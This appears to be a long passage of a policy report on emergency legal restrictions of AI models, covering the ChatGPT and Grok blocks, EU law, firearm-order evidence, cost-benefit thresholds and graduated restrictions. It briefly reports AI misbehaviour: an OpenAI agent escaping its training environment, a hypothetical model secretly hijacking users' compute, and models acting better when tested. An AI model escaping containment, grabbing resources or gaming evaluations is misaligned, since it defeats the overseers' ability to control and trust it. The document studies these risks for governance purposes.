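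ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, 29 days after the order. ANSA (2023) reports that OpenAI had given European users and non-users more information and made it easier for them to exercise their rights. A new page described the personal data used in training, according to Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023). OpenAI also offered an opt-out form to users throughout Europe, so the Italian order changed the service in countries that had never restricted it. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the Garante was still waiting for the age verification system and the media campaign.

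### The fine and the appeal

The inquiry lasted far longer than the block. The Garante notified OpenAI of its formal allegations in January 2024. On November 2, 2024, about 19 months after the emergency order, it decided to fine the company €15 million, and it announced the fine that December. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis.

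The fine also covered OpenAI's alleged failure to carry out the media campaign, which was one of the conditions for restoring its service. The Garante did not reinstate the block, but it ordered a new six-month campaign.

OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's ordinary court. The appeal automatically halted the order for a new campaign. In March 2025, a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the Garante's decision because the authority had lost its power to decide the case.

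The reason was the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, under which a company that handles data across several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the Italian block, but the Irish authority did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until February 15, 2024. The judge held that the Garante should then have sent the unfinished case to Ireland.

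The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date, though it had already sent Ireland the files on continuing violations. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision.

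The ruling did not clear OpenAI of the alleged violations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes that the court never examined them and predicts that the Irish authority will. The court also did not annul the 2023 block, which was not part of the appeal.

Almost three years after the block, no court had ruled on the main allegations behind it. A regulator can act on an allegation within hours and have its order obeyed, but the company may give in or the case may move elsewhere before anyone tests whether the allegation was true. In this case the harm was modest, since OpenAI lost one national market for four weeks and made changes that many users probably wanted. A longer block on the same unproven allegations would have been much harder to defend.

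### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network, X. In early 2026 governments learned that users were using it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday, January 10, and Malaysia did so on Sunday, making them the first countries to block it. Grok had already limited image generation to paying users, but critics said this did not fully solve the problem.

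TechNode Global (2026) reports that before the block, Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and January 8. The notices demanded technical safeguards against images that would break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. In its two replies, X relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator considered this inadequate because the danger came from the tool's design and a victim can report an image only after somebody has made it. It called the block a "preventive and proportionate measure" that would last until X had effective safeguards, particularly for women and children.

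Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok and demanded an explanation from X at the same time. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* identifies the legal basis as a 2020 ministerial regulation, which requires online services to ensure they do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. The ministry said its initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photographs of Indonesian residents.

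The evidence was stronger than in most of the cases described so far. The harm had already happened and was continuing, and the images were proof of it, so nobody had to forecast what Grok might do.

On January 14, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, according to Channels Television (2026). Malaysian officials met X's representatives a week later and ended the block on January 23, after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator lifted the block after X confirmed it had put the required measures in place, and that the authorities would keep monitoring the service.

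Indonesia took longer to lift its block. The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026) reports that the minister told legislators on January 26 that Grok was still blocked while the government waited to be sure it complied. INP Polri's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp’s Compliance Commitment* (2026) reports that access began to return conditionally on February 1, 22 days after the block. X had sent the minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and an incident response procedure. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official who called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry said it would check the measures and block Grok again if X broke its promises.

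Both governments seem to have let Grok return largely because of the company's assurances. In their statements, they mention meetings, letters and future monitoring, but not a test of the new safeguards before the service came back. Such a test would have been fairly easy. Officials could have uploaded photographs of adult volunteers and tried to get sexual images out of Grok, including with tricks that users had already shared online. The US government retested Fable 5's safeguards before letting it return, even though hacking abilities are much harder to assess than whether a chatbot will undress someone in a photograph.

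It is also unclear how much the blocks achieved. X made its changes during an international backlash and might have made them without the blocks. Many people could get around a national block, and a block in Malaysia could not stop a user in another country from making sexual images of a Malaysian woman. It also cut off Malaysians who used Grok to draft emails or write code. An order to disable the editing of photographs of real people would have been narrower and protected more victims. But only X and xAI could have carried it out, and the Malaysian regulator had already asked them twice for better safeguards.

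Other governments took slower routes. Ng and Tarigan report that Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's global revenue or a court order blocking the site. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, opened its own investigation on January 26, after Malaysia had already blocked Grok and restored access. The Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU.

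### National measures under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on its models. The Act has one procedure for restricting dangerous systems and another for restricting general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The responsible national body is a market surveillance authority, the kind of agency that checks whether toys or machines on sale are safe. If it has sufficient reason to think a system presents such a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days.

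If the company does not do enough, the authority must take "provisional measures", which can include banning the system from the national market. It normally has to give the company at least ten working days to respond first. In an urgent case, it can act immediately and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards, much as a judge does with an ex parte order.

The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system allegedly breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on AI that manipulates people into seriously harming themselves. If nobody objects in time, the law treats the measure as justified, and other countries' authorities are supposed to restrict the system too. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice, to decide whether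 the measure was justified. If the Commission rejects the measure, the country must withdraw it.

The word "provisional" is therefore a little misleading. If a French authority banned an AI system on March 1 and the other governments did nothing, the ban would become more secure around June 1 instead of expiring, and it could spread to the rest of the EU. The deadlines protect other countries from a mistaken or protectionist measure, but the authority does not have to prove the danger again by then, as a petitioner in a firearm case must.

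National authorities can no longer act alone under Article 79 against most of the best-known chatbots. The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. According to the European Parliament's summary, the office has exclusive authority over a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the office's authority extends to AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

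ChatGPT would normally fall under the AI Office, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. So would xAI's Grok, which is also part of X. A small company's recruitment tool built on somebody else's model would usually stay with a national authority. National authorities also remain responsible for AI in products such as medical devices and for several sensitive uses, including law enforcement and border control. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives August 2, 2026, as the start date of the office's exclusive authority.

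This arrangement should stop 27 countries from giving one company contradictory orders. It also means a country that sees a danger early may have to persuade Brussels to act. Italy was the only country that blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and a single EU regulator might not have moved as fast.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The article took effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

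A company that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before any request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This would give a negotiated release, like Anthropic's in June, a formal legal basis.

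Under Article 93, the Commission may ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Taken literally, it would let the Commission remove a model from the market whenever it found this "necessary and appropriate", even without the grounds it needs to request risk reduction. An EU court would probably reject that reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but Article 93 could have stated the test for the most severe measure more clearly.

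Under a recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by Springlex (2024), a provider has the procedural rights that EU law gives to sellers of other products. These include a statement of the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, a chance to respond before it applies. The provider could also challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. But Article 93 sets no maximum length for a restriction and no date for reviewing it.

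Article 93 would have suited the dispute over Fable 5 better than American export controls did, because it deals with a model's risks. The Commission would have had to state its grounds in writing, and a restriction would have covered only the EU market. But like the AI Kill Switch Act, Article 93 might not apply to a model that a company has not yet put on the market.

No authority appears to have used Article 79 or Article 93 to restrict an AI product. The Commission could not yet enforce Article 93 when the Grok scandal broke in January 2026, which is one reason it turned to the Digital Services Act.

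### Urgent measures under privacy and platform law

When Italy's Garante issued its order on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no lead regulator in the EU, so the Garante could use its ordinary powers. Today it would have to leave the case to Ireland's regulator unless it could show an urgent need to protect people's rights. If it could, Article 66 of the GDPR would let it act at once, but only in Italy and for no more than three months. It would also have to give its reasons to the European Data Protection Board, the European Commission and the other authorities concerned.

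If the Garante needed more than three months, it could ask the Board for an urgent opinion or a binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks. The original Italian block lasted 29 days, so it would have fitted within the three-month limit. Most restrictions that are lifted once the developer adds a notice or a form would probably fit too.

The GDPR can apply to almost any chatbot, because nearly all of them process personal data about people in the EU. However, authorities can use it only to address data protection problems. An authority could act against a chatbot that leaked private conversations, for example, but it would struggle to justify acting against a model because it was good at finding software flaws.

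The Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries, such as social networks, hosting companies and search engines. The law applies to Grok because Grok is part of X. It is less certain whether the law covers a chatbot on its own website, because the law is mainly about material that users supply, while the company's model writes the chatbot's answers. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine.

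Article 51 of the Act allows a court to restrict access to a service for four weeks at the national regulator's request. The regulator can request this only if it has exhausted its other powers and the company is still violating the Act in a way that causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The regulator must first demand an action plan from the company's management. If that does not work, it normally has to give interested parties at least two weeks to comment before it goes to court.

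The court can allow the regulator to extend the restriction by four weeks at a time, up to a number of times it sets in advance. Before each extension, the regulator must consider whether the company has still not ended the violation and whether the block unduly restricts access to lawful information. The provider and others with a legitimate interest can take part in the court case, so a business that depended on the service could object.

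This is probably the fairest of the four procedures, but it is too slow for most emergencies. In Grok's case, X's European base is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator would have had to apply to an Irish court, perhaps at the Commission's request. Sexual images of children are a serious crime, but X could have disputed whether they threatened anyone's "safety" under Article 51. The European process would have taken weeks or months even if everything went well, whereas Malaysia acted eight days after its first notice. The Commission can act faster against the largest platforms by ordering interim measures under a separate article, if there is a risk of serious damage to users.

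| Power | Trigger | Decision-maker | Maximum length | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act, and the company fails to correct it | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems under its authority | No fixed limit; three months for objections, or 30 days for a prohibited practice | National courts, or the EU courts against the AI Office |
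| AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate to restrict a general-purpose model | European Commission | No fixed limit | EU General Court |
| GDPR, Article 66 | Urgent need to protect people's data rights | National data protection authority | Three months | National courts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 51 | A continuing violation causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens life or safety | National court, at the regulator's request | Four weeks, renewable a fixed number of times | Higher national courts |

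Unlike the two laws with a fixed limit, the AI Act was written with powerful AI models in mind, but a company restricted under either of the Act's powers could wait indefinitely for an official to allow its product back on the market. The Commission could correct this without new legislation by putting an end date in each request under Article 93 and making a new request if the danger continued.

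## How much evidence should be enough

The laws described so far don't specify how likely a disaster must be before restricting a model makes sense. They use words such as "imminent" and "necessary", and nobody has turned those words into numbers. Judges who issue firearm orders have no number either, but researchers have tried to estimate how many orders it takes to prevent one death. Their results are the best available evidence on what happens when a state acts on a forecast that someone is dangerous.

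### Firearm orders per suicide averted

Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, counted at least 84,003 petitions for firearm orders between 1999 and 2025 (*Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*). Most research on these orders concerns suicide.

In 2017 Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues published a study of 762 people in Connecticut whose guns the police had removed between 1999 and 2013. Twenty-one of them died by suicide, six with a gun. The researchers had no similar group who had kept their guns, so they could not simply compare death rates. *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders* (Miller, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Swanson's team dealt with this.

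The researchers first estimate the number of suicide attempts from the number of deaths. About 90% of people who shoot themselves die, but only 2% or 3% of those who overdose on drugs do. By Miller and colleagues' figures, six gun deaths therefore imply about seven attempts with a gun, two overdose deaths imply 80 overdoses, and all 21 deaths together imply 187 attempts. The researchers then assume that the same people would have made the same number of attempts if they had kept their guns. They estimate what share of those attempts would have involved a gun, calculate how many people would have died, and subtract the number who actually did.

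The answer depends heavily on the share of suicide attempts that would have involved a gun. Swanson's team highlighted a share of 70%, which gave 93 expected deaths, compared with 21 actual deaths. By that estimate, the 762 orders averted 72 suicides, or about one for every ten orders. The team also offered a more cautious estimate of one for every 20.

Miller and colleagues replaced the 70% with a figure from the records of more than 25 million California adults. Among male handgun owners who killed themselves, 88% used a gun. But people survive dozens of overdoses for every one that is fatal, so guns accounted for only about 28% of these men's estimated attempts. With that share, the Connecticut orders would have averted 34 suicides, or one for every 22 orders.

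Even this estimate depends heavily on a few deaths. Two overdose deaths and one death from cutting account for about 157 of the 187 estimated attempts, because those methods are rarely fatal. Without the death from cutting, the same calculation would give one suicide averted for about every 60 orders.

Swanson's team also studied Indiana. *Criminal Justice and Suicide Outcomes with Indiana's Risk-Based Gun Seizure Law* (2019) covers 395 gun removals and 14 suicides, and the estimate was again one life saved for every ten removals. That agreement depends on the team's assumption of a 39% gun share in Indiana. Miller and colleagues calculate that the 70% share from Connecticut would have given one life saved for every five removals.

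A later and much larger study, *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues, 2024), traced 4,583 people who had received orders in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington by June 2020. Forty-five died by suicide, 20 of them with a gun. Assuming a gun share of 39%, the study estimated that about 315 would have died by suicide without the orders, or one suicide averted for every 17 orders. With Miller's share of 28%, the estimate was one for every 23 or 24. The orders seemed more effective among the 2,850 people whose petitions mentioned a risk of suicide, averting one suicide for every 13 or 18 orders, depending on the share assumed.

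These numbers depend on almost 800 unobserved suicide attempts without a gun, and the researchers could not calculate a margin of error. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any lives the orders saved by getting people help before they attempted suicide. Eight of the 20 gun suicides happened while an order was active. The other 12 happened after the person could have asked for the guns back, so the danger sometimes outlasted the order.

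Murders are harder to study because so few respondents go on to commit one. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (Wintemute, Pear and colleagues, 2019) examined 159 court records from California and found 21 cases in which someone sought an order to prevent a mass shooting. The authorities recovered 52 guns. None of the threatened shootings had happened by early August 2019, but Wintemute and colleagues did not claim that the orders were the reason. Nobody knows how many of the 21 threats would have been carried out without the orders. A later study, described in UC Davis' *California’s ‘Red Flag’ Law Utilized for 58 Threatened Mass Shootings*, found more cases from the law's first three years, but they cannot answer that question either.

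An AI catastrophe would be more like a mass shooting than a suicide because it would be rare, and if an order prevented one, there would be no event to count.

### Effects on whole states

Researchers have also looked for a fall in deaths across whole populations. *Effects of Risk-Based Firearm Seizure Laws in Connecticut and Indiana* (Kivisto and Phalen, 2018) estimated that Connecticut's law reduced gun suicides by 13.7% after the Virginia Tech shooting, when police began using it more. But suicides by other methods rose enough to offset this reduction. In Indiana, suicides fell overall.

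Such studies can easily miss a real effect. Swanson and colleagues mention one that found no significant change in San Diego County, but courts there had issued only 355 orders in four years, in a population of 2.6 million. The working paper *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners* covers only Californians who own handguns. It estimates that the law prevented 4.2 suicides per 100,000 owners, but the margin of error includes zero.

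*Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared counties in four states that had passed laws allowing these orders with counties in eight states that had not, and estimated that the laws prevented 675 gun suicides. This estimate is hard to believe. It comes from a single year, in which the laws supposedly cut gun suicides by 3.79 per 100,000 people, but the counties with the laws averaged only 2.1 gun suicides per 100,000 over the whole study. For the estimate to be right, their rate that year would have had to climb to nearly three times its usual level without the laws.

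In *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence*, Rochford and Ashok (2026) compared each of ten states that had adopted such a law to a weighted blend of states without one, chosen to match it before the law took effect. Firearm violence fell in Massachusetts and Rhode Island relative to their blends, mostly because of fewer nonfatal shootings. It did not change in Florida, Oregon, Vermont or Washington, and the other four states gave no usable result. The two declines were so large that Rochford and Ashok suspect something besides the orders contributed to them.

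The states' results give no sign that a higher or lower standard of proof makes the orders work better, though a handful of states is too few to be sure. Massachusetts requires only that the danger be more likely than not, while Rhode Island requires clear and convincing evidence. Outcomes did not change in Washington, which uses the lower standard, or in Florida, which uses the higher one.

RAND (2026), a research organisation, has finished a ten-year review of American gun policy that drew on 207 studies, and its researchers say many areas still lack rigorous work. According to the website We Are The Mighty, RAND found only limited evidence that firearm orders reduce suicide. RAND reportedly found stronger evidence for disarming people under domestic violence orders, particularly where the law requires them to hand over their guns.

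Firearm orders probably prevent some suicides, and one for every 20 orders is a reasonable guess. If that is right, 19 of every 20 respondents lose their guns for some months without the order saving their lives. Many people would accept this trade because a temporary loss of guns matters much less than a death. The judge may still have been right in the other 19 cases, because the finding was that the person was dangerous, and most dangerous situations do not end in a death.

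### A threshold for restricting a model

The same reasoning can show when an order against an AI model is worth its cost. Suppose someone suspects that a model has a dangerous flaw. Let p be the chance that the flaw is real and would cause the harm if the model stayed available. Let L be the loss if it did, e the share of that loss the order would prevent, and C the cost of the order. The order pays when:

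p × e × L > C

The lowest value of p that justifies an order is therefore C divided by e × L.

In an invented example, withdrawing a model for a couple of months would cost its developer and customers $0.5 billion. The suspected flaw could let criminals do $100 billion in damage, and the withdrawal would prevent half of it, because some criminals would find another tool. The threshold for ordering the withdrawal is then a 1% chance that the flaw is real, or $0.5 billion ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion).

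An official who acted at exactly 1% would issue 200 orders for each harm averted, at a total cost of $100 billion. Two of the models would have a real flaw, and preventing half the loss from each would save $100 billion. The orders would therefore break even, although there would be ten times as many per harm averted as in the firearm studies.

The cost C has to include more than the developer's lost sales. If a hospital's security team uses the model to find holes in the hospital's systems, C also includes any break-in the team would have prevented with it. The threshold also depends on e, the share of the loss that withdrawing the model would prevent. If a rival sells a model with nearly the same abilities, e might be only 5%, which would raise the threshold from 1% to 10%.

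A legislature can allow restrictions based on a 1% chance of disaster if it applies the legal standard of proof to the facts instead of to the disaster, since even the weaker civil standard requires proof that something is more likely than not. It could require clear and convincing evidence that a jailbreak works and that it unlocks a specific ability, and then let the judge decide whether a small chance of an enormous loss justifies a restriction. Firearm laws already do something similar, because the petitioner has to prove that the respondent is dangerous without having to prove that he will kill someone.

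### What a pause for testing adds

A temporary order makes more sense if someone uses the time to find out whether the flaw is real. Suppose engineers have a test that catches 90% of real flaws but wrongly flags 5% of sound models (these figures are also invented).

If 10,000 models each have a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, about 100 will have one. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would fail 90 of the 100 dangerous models and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. About 15% of the 585 models that fail would be dangerous, compared with about 0.1%, or ten, of the 9,415 that pass.

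In the example, 1% was barely enough to justify an order. If the model fails the test, it is 15 times over that threshold, and the official should extend the restriction. If it passes, it is far below the threshold and should go back on the market.

The main argument for temporary orders is that they let an official test a suspect model before deciding whether to restrict it for longer. In the example, a long restriction on every suspect model would only break even. Suppose the official instead pauses each model briefly for the test, at a cost of $50 million, and imposes the full restriction only if the model fails. About 6% of models fail, so the pause and any later restriction cost an average of $79 million per suspect model and prevent about $450 million in expected losses. The official could justify this approach even on much weaker suspicions, down to a chance of about 0.17%.

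Most of that gain comes from the test, though, and engineers can often test a model while the public is still using it. The pause adds protection only while the test is running. If the danger were spread evenly over a year, a one-week pause would prevent only about $10 million in expected losses, at a cost of $50 million. In that case, the official should leave the model online during the test. The pause would pay for itself only if at least a tenth of the year's danger fell in that week, for example because instructions for a jailbreak had just appeared online. Firearm laws that require an imminent danger follow the same logic. A pause may also be necessary if the developer won't otherwise cooperate with the test.

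A harder problem is that nobody knows p. The 1% in the example might come from a few engineers' intuitions, and others might say 10% or 0.01%. The next table repeats the test with different starting estimates and the same 1% threshold.

| Chance of a real flaw before the test | After a failed test | After a passed test | What the official should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.001% | Leave the model available either way |
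| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% | Restrict it only if it fails |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | Restrict it only if it fails |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | Restrict it either way |

Someone who initially put the chance of a real flaw at 10% would keep the model off the market even if it passed the test, while someone who started at 0.01% would leave it available even if it failed. Because the result would not change either person's decision, a temporary order meant to gather information would not resolve their disagreement. They would need a much more accurate test, or several tests with different weaknesses. If the model also failed a second, independent test with the same error rates, the chance of a real flaw would rise from 15% to about 77%.

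The size of the loss is just as uncertain. The threshold rises to 10% if L is $10 billion instead of $100 billion, and falls to 0.1% if L is $1 trillion.

Separating the possible harms helps a little. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in fraud and one chance in 10,000 of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $150 million, so an order costing $500 million would cost more than it could save. But if the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1.05 billion, and an order that prevents half of it saves slightly more than it costs. The decision depends on which estimate of that chance is right, and nobody has a reliable way to tell.

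The test's error rates may also be guesses. Engineers can measure them only by trying the test on models whose flaws they already know, and there may be very few models with known catastrophic flaws. If the test wrongly flagged 30% of sound models instead of 5%, a failure would raise the chance of a real flaw from 1% to only about 3%. A model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested, which would make a pass less reassuring.

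The calculation is still useful because an official has to write down the estimates behind an order, which lets a judge or developer ask which of them would have to change for the order to be a mistake. It also favours cheaper restrictions when the evidence is poor. If disabling one feature costs $10 million and prevents as much harm as withdrawing the model, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.02%, and the dispute over p matters much less.

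### Who would supply the evidence

In firearm cases, the evidence usually reaches the court through the police. Swanson and colleagues found that police filed all the petitions studied in Connecticut, 97.6% in California and 88.8% in Washington. In Maryland, however, intimate partners filed 31.7% and other relatives 7.4%. Letting more people petition may be worthwhile, since Brown and colleagues describe a well-controlled study which found that firearm orders reduced suicides where relatives and clinicians could petition as well as the police.

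A developer's own employees know the most about its AI models. They can read the internal logs, they know which tests a model failed, and they may be the only people who know that an unreleased model exists. But they risk their jobs and their shares in the company by speaking up. An employee who went straight to court might have to reveal trade secrets or instructions for misusing the model in order to prove anything. It would be better to let employees report confidentially to a regulator with the power to demand the logs and file the petition itself. The law would have to protect them from dismissal even if the danger turned out to be small, as long as they had honestly believed it was real.

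Employees can be wrong, or angry about something else, but a regulator that can check the logs does not have to trust their judgment or motives.

Outside evaluators are the obvious choice to run the test during a pause. They can publish their methods and, at least for common flaws, their error rates. But they usually need the developer's permission to examine a model closely, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to file a petition against it. The regulator could reduce this problem by appointing the evaluator and guaranteeing its access while the order lasts.

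Rivals have the skill to find flaws and a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rivals report half of all real flaws but also accuse a quarter of the sound models. A rival's complaint would then raise the chance of a real flaw from 1% to only 2%, whereas a failed test raises it to 15%. The complaint would justify a closer look but not much more.

A rival's complaint is far more useful if it includes the exact prompts and results. Other people can then repeat the experiment, as officials tried to do when they took Amazon's findings on Fable 5 to the National Security Agency, so the rival's motive hardly matters. The regulator could also run the same test on the rival's own models. That would discourage companies from reporting a competitor for a flaw they share, and partly answer the objection that an order singles out one company.

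### Whether developers would report less

Regulators will often depend on the developer to tell them that something has gone wrong. If a report can lead to a shutdown, the developer has a reason to keep quiet.

A developer could have a strong financial reason not to report a serious incident. Suppose nobody outside the company knows about the incident, and a shutdown would cost the company $500 million. If the developer thinks a report has a 20% chance of causing a shutdown, reporting has an expected cost of $100 million. If it says nothing and has a 5% chance of being found out and shut down anyway, the expected cost is $25 million.

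A fine for concealment would have to be about $1.5 billion to make up the difference. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is far lower, at $1 million. The AI Kill Switch Act's ordinary daily fine would also fall short, totaling about $365 million after six months of silence.

The figures leave out other reasons to report. If the flaw later hurts people, they can sue, and evidence that the company hid an earlier incident would help their case. Many engineers would also want to warn people. But an emergency law shouldn't rely on every company acting on conscience when $500 million is at stake.

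Protecting developers that report quickly could work better than raising the fine. Suppose that, under the law, a developer that reported quickly, shared its logs and began a repair would normally face only a narrow restriction, such as losing one feature, at a cost of $50 million. With the same 20% chance of an order, the expected cost of reporting would be $10 million, which is less than the $25 million cost of staying silent, even without a fine.

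A flaw is just as dangerous when the developer reports it voluntarily, so the regulator has to be able to order a full shutdown if nothing less would stop an attack. The law can therefore protect a company from being punished for the report, but it can't guarantee that the model will stay online. It could still require the regulator to try a narrow restriction first, unless there was strong evidence that the restriction would fail. A company might abuse this protection by waiting to report a known problem until a journalist was about to publish it, so the protection should cover only reports made within a few days of discovery.

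Protecting whistleblowers also gives the company a reason to report. If employees can speak safely, the chance of being found out might rise from 5% to 25%, and staying silent would then have an expected cost of $125 million. The company would do better to report first, even with no protection for reporting.

Another option is to send incident reports to a separate body that studies them but cannot impose restrictions. It would pass a report to the regulator only if people were in immediate danger. Companies would probably tell this body more than they would tell the regulator. But its staff would have to judge which dangers were immediate, and companies would soon learn to describe their incidents as posing no immediate danger.

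Companies may also avoid looking for flaws. Fines for concealing flaws and protections for disclosing them apply only to flaws a company has found, so a developer that fears a shutdown can simply run fewer tests. Some tests should probably be compulsory for every large developer and run by outsiders. Companies would then gain little by staying ignorant, and careful companies would not be the only ones whose flaws came to light.

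## What can be switched off

An official who has enough evidence to act must still decide what to restrict. Most of the options milder than a shutdown come from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report takes the way cybersecurity teams respond to a break-in and applies it to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It proposes limits on who may use a model, how often, with which abilities and for what purposes, with a shutdown as the last step. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote for developers, not governments, and hoped that milder options would make a company more willing to act early. The graduated orders in the AI Kill Switch Act follow much the same idea.

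Their list covers only released models. An order could also apply to a model that the developer uses internally, a model still in training, or the computers themselves. The table lists the restrictions from mildest to strongest.

| Restriction | Who must act | How to check | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one capability | Developer | Outside testers try to get the capability back | Jailbreaks, and harms nobody thought to block |
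| Limiting users | Developer | Auditors compare accounts with the approved list | Misuse through approved accounts |
| Throttling | Developer | Inspectors try to exceed the limit | Harms that need only a few answers |
| Ending public access | Developer and the cloud companies that resell the model | Anyone can try to use it | Internal use, and copies of the weights |
| Ending internal use | Developer | Resident auditors, computing records, employees | Stolen copies, and other models in the company |
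| Halting a training run | Developer or data centre operator | Inspectors monitor the data centre | Models that already exist |
| Cutting off computing power | Data centre operator or cloud company | Inspectors confirm that the chips are off | Chips that nobody has located |

### Restrictions on a released model

The most precise restriction removes one dangerous ability and leaves the rest of the model in use. The developer can disconnect a tool such as web browsing, filter out answers that look like malware, or retrain the model to refuse certain requests. Retraining usually only steers a model away from dangerous answers, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so a jailbreak may still produce them. Disconnecting a tool is more reliable, but the developer still needs to check that the model is cut off. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September did so from a training environment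 that should have contained it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with restrictions of this kind. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. But when someone asked for help developing advanced language models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without any notice. Developers noticed within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that some accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it.

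A government might also want a hidden restriction, because an attacker who sees a refusal knows to try different wording. But a user who gets a bad answer would not know whether the model or the order caused it, and a programmer might use the bad answer. Outside evaluators, at least, would need to know about the restriction to test it.

Limiting users works better when the danger comes from particular people. A blocklist shuts out known offenders, while an allowlist admits only approved users. Anthropic used an allowlist in April 2026 for Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. The World Economic Forum (2026) names Apple, Google and Microsoft among these organisations. A developer can easily identify its paying customers, but may need another company's help to identify people who use the model through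 that company's app.

O'Brien and colleagues describe two imaginary incidents in which an allowlist fails. In one, criminals use a leaked rival model to find ways around a company's filters. The company considers keeping its approved customers online, but decides that the criminals could break into those accounts too. In the other, a model working on an antiviral drug secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The company cuts off everyone except essential users, but about 15% of their requests still return unrelated answers, because limiting who can use the model doesn't correct the model's own behavior.

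Throttling helps when the harm depends on volume. Suppose a fraudster needs 100,000 personalised messages and the developer allows each account 100 requests an hour. One account would need about six weeks, but 100 accounts would need only ten hours, so the developer would also have to limit how many accounts a person can open. Throttling does almost nothing to stop someone who needs one good answer about how to make a pathogen more infectious.

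Ending public access is the easiest restriction to check, since anyone can try to use the model. The order has to cover resellers as well as the developer. InfoQ (2026) refers to announcements of Fable 5 by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. A partner with its own copy of a model might be able to keep it running.

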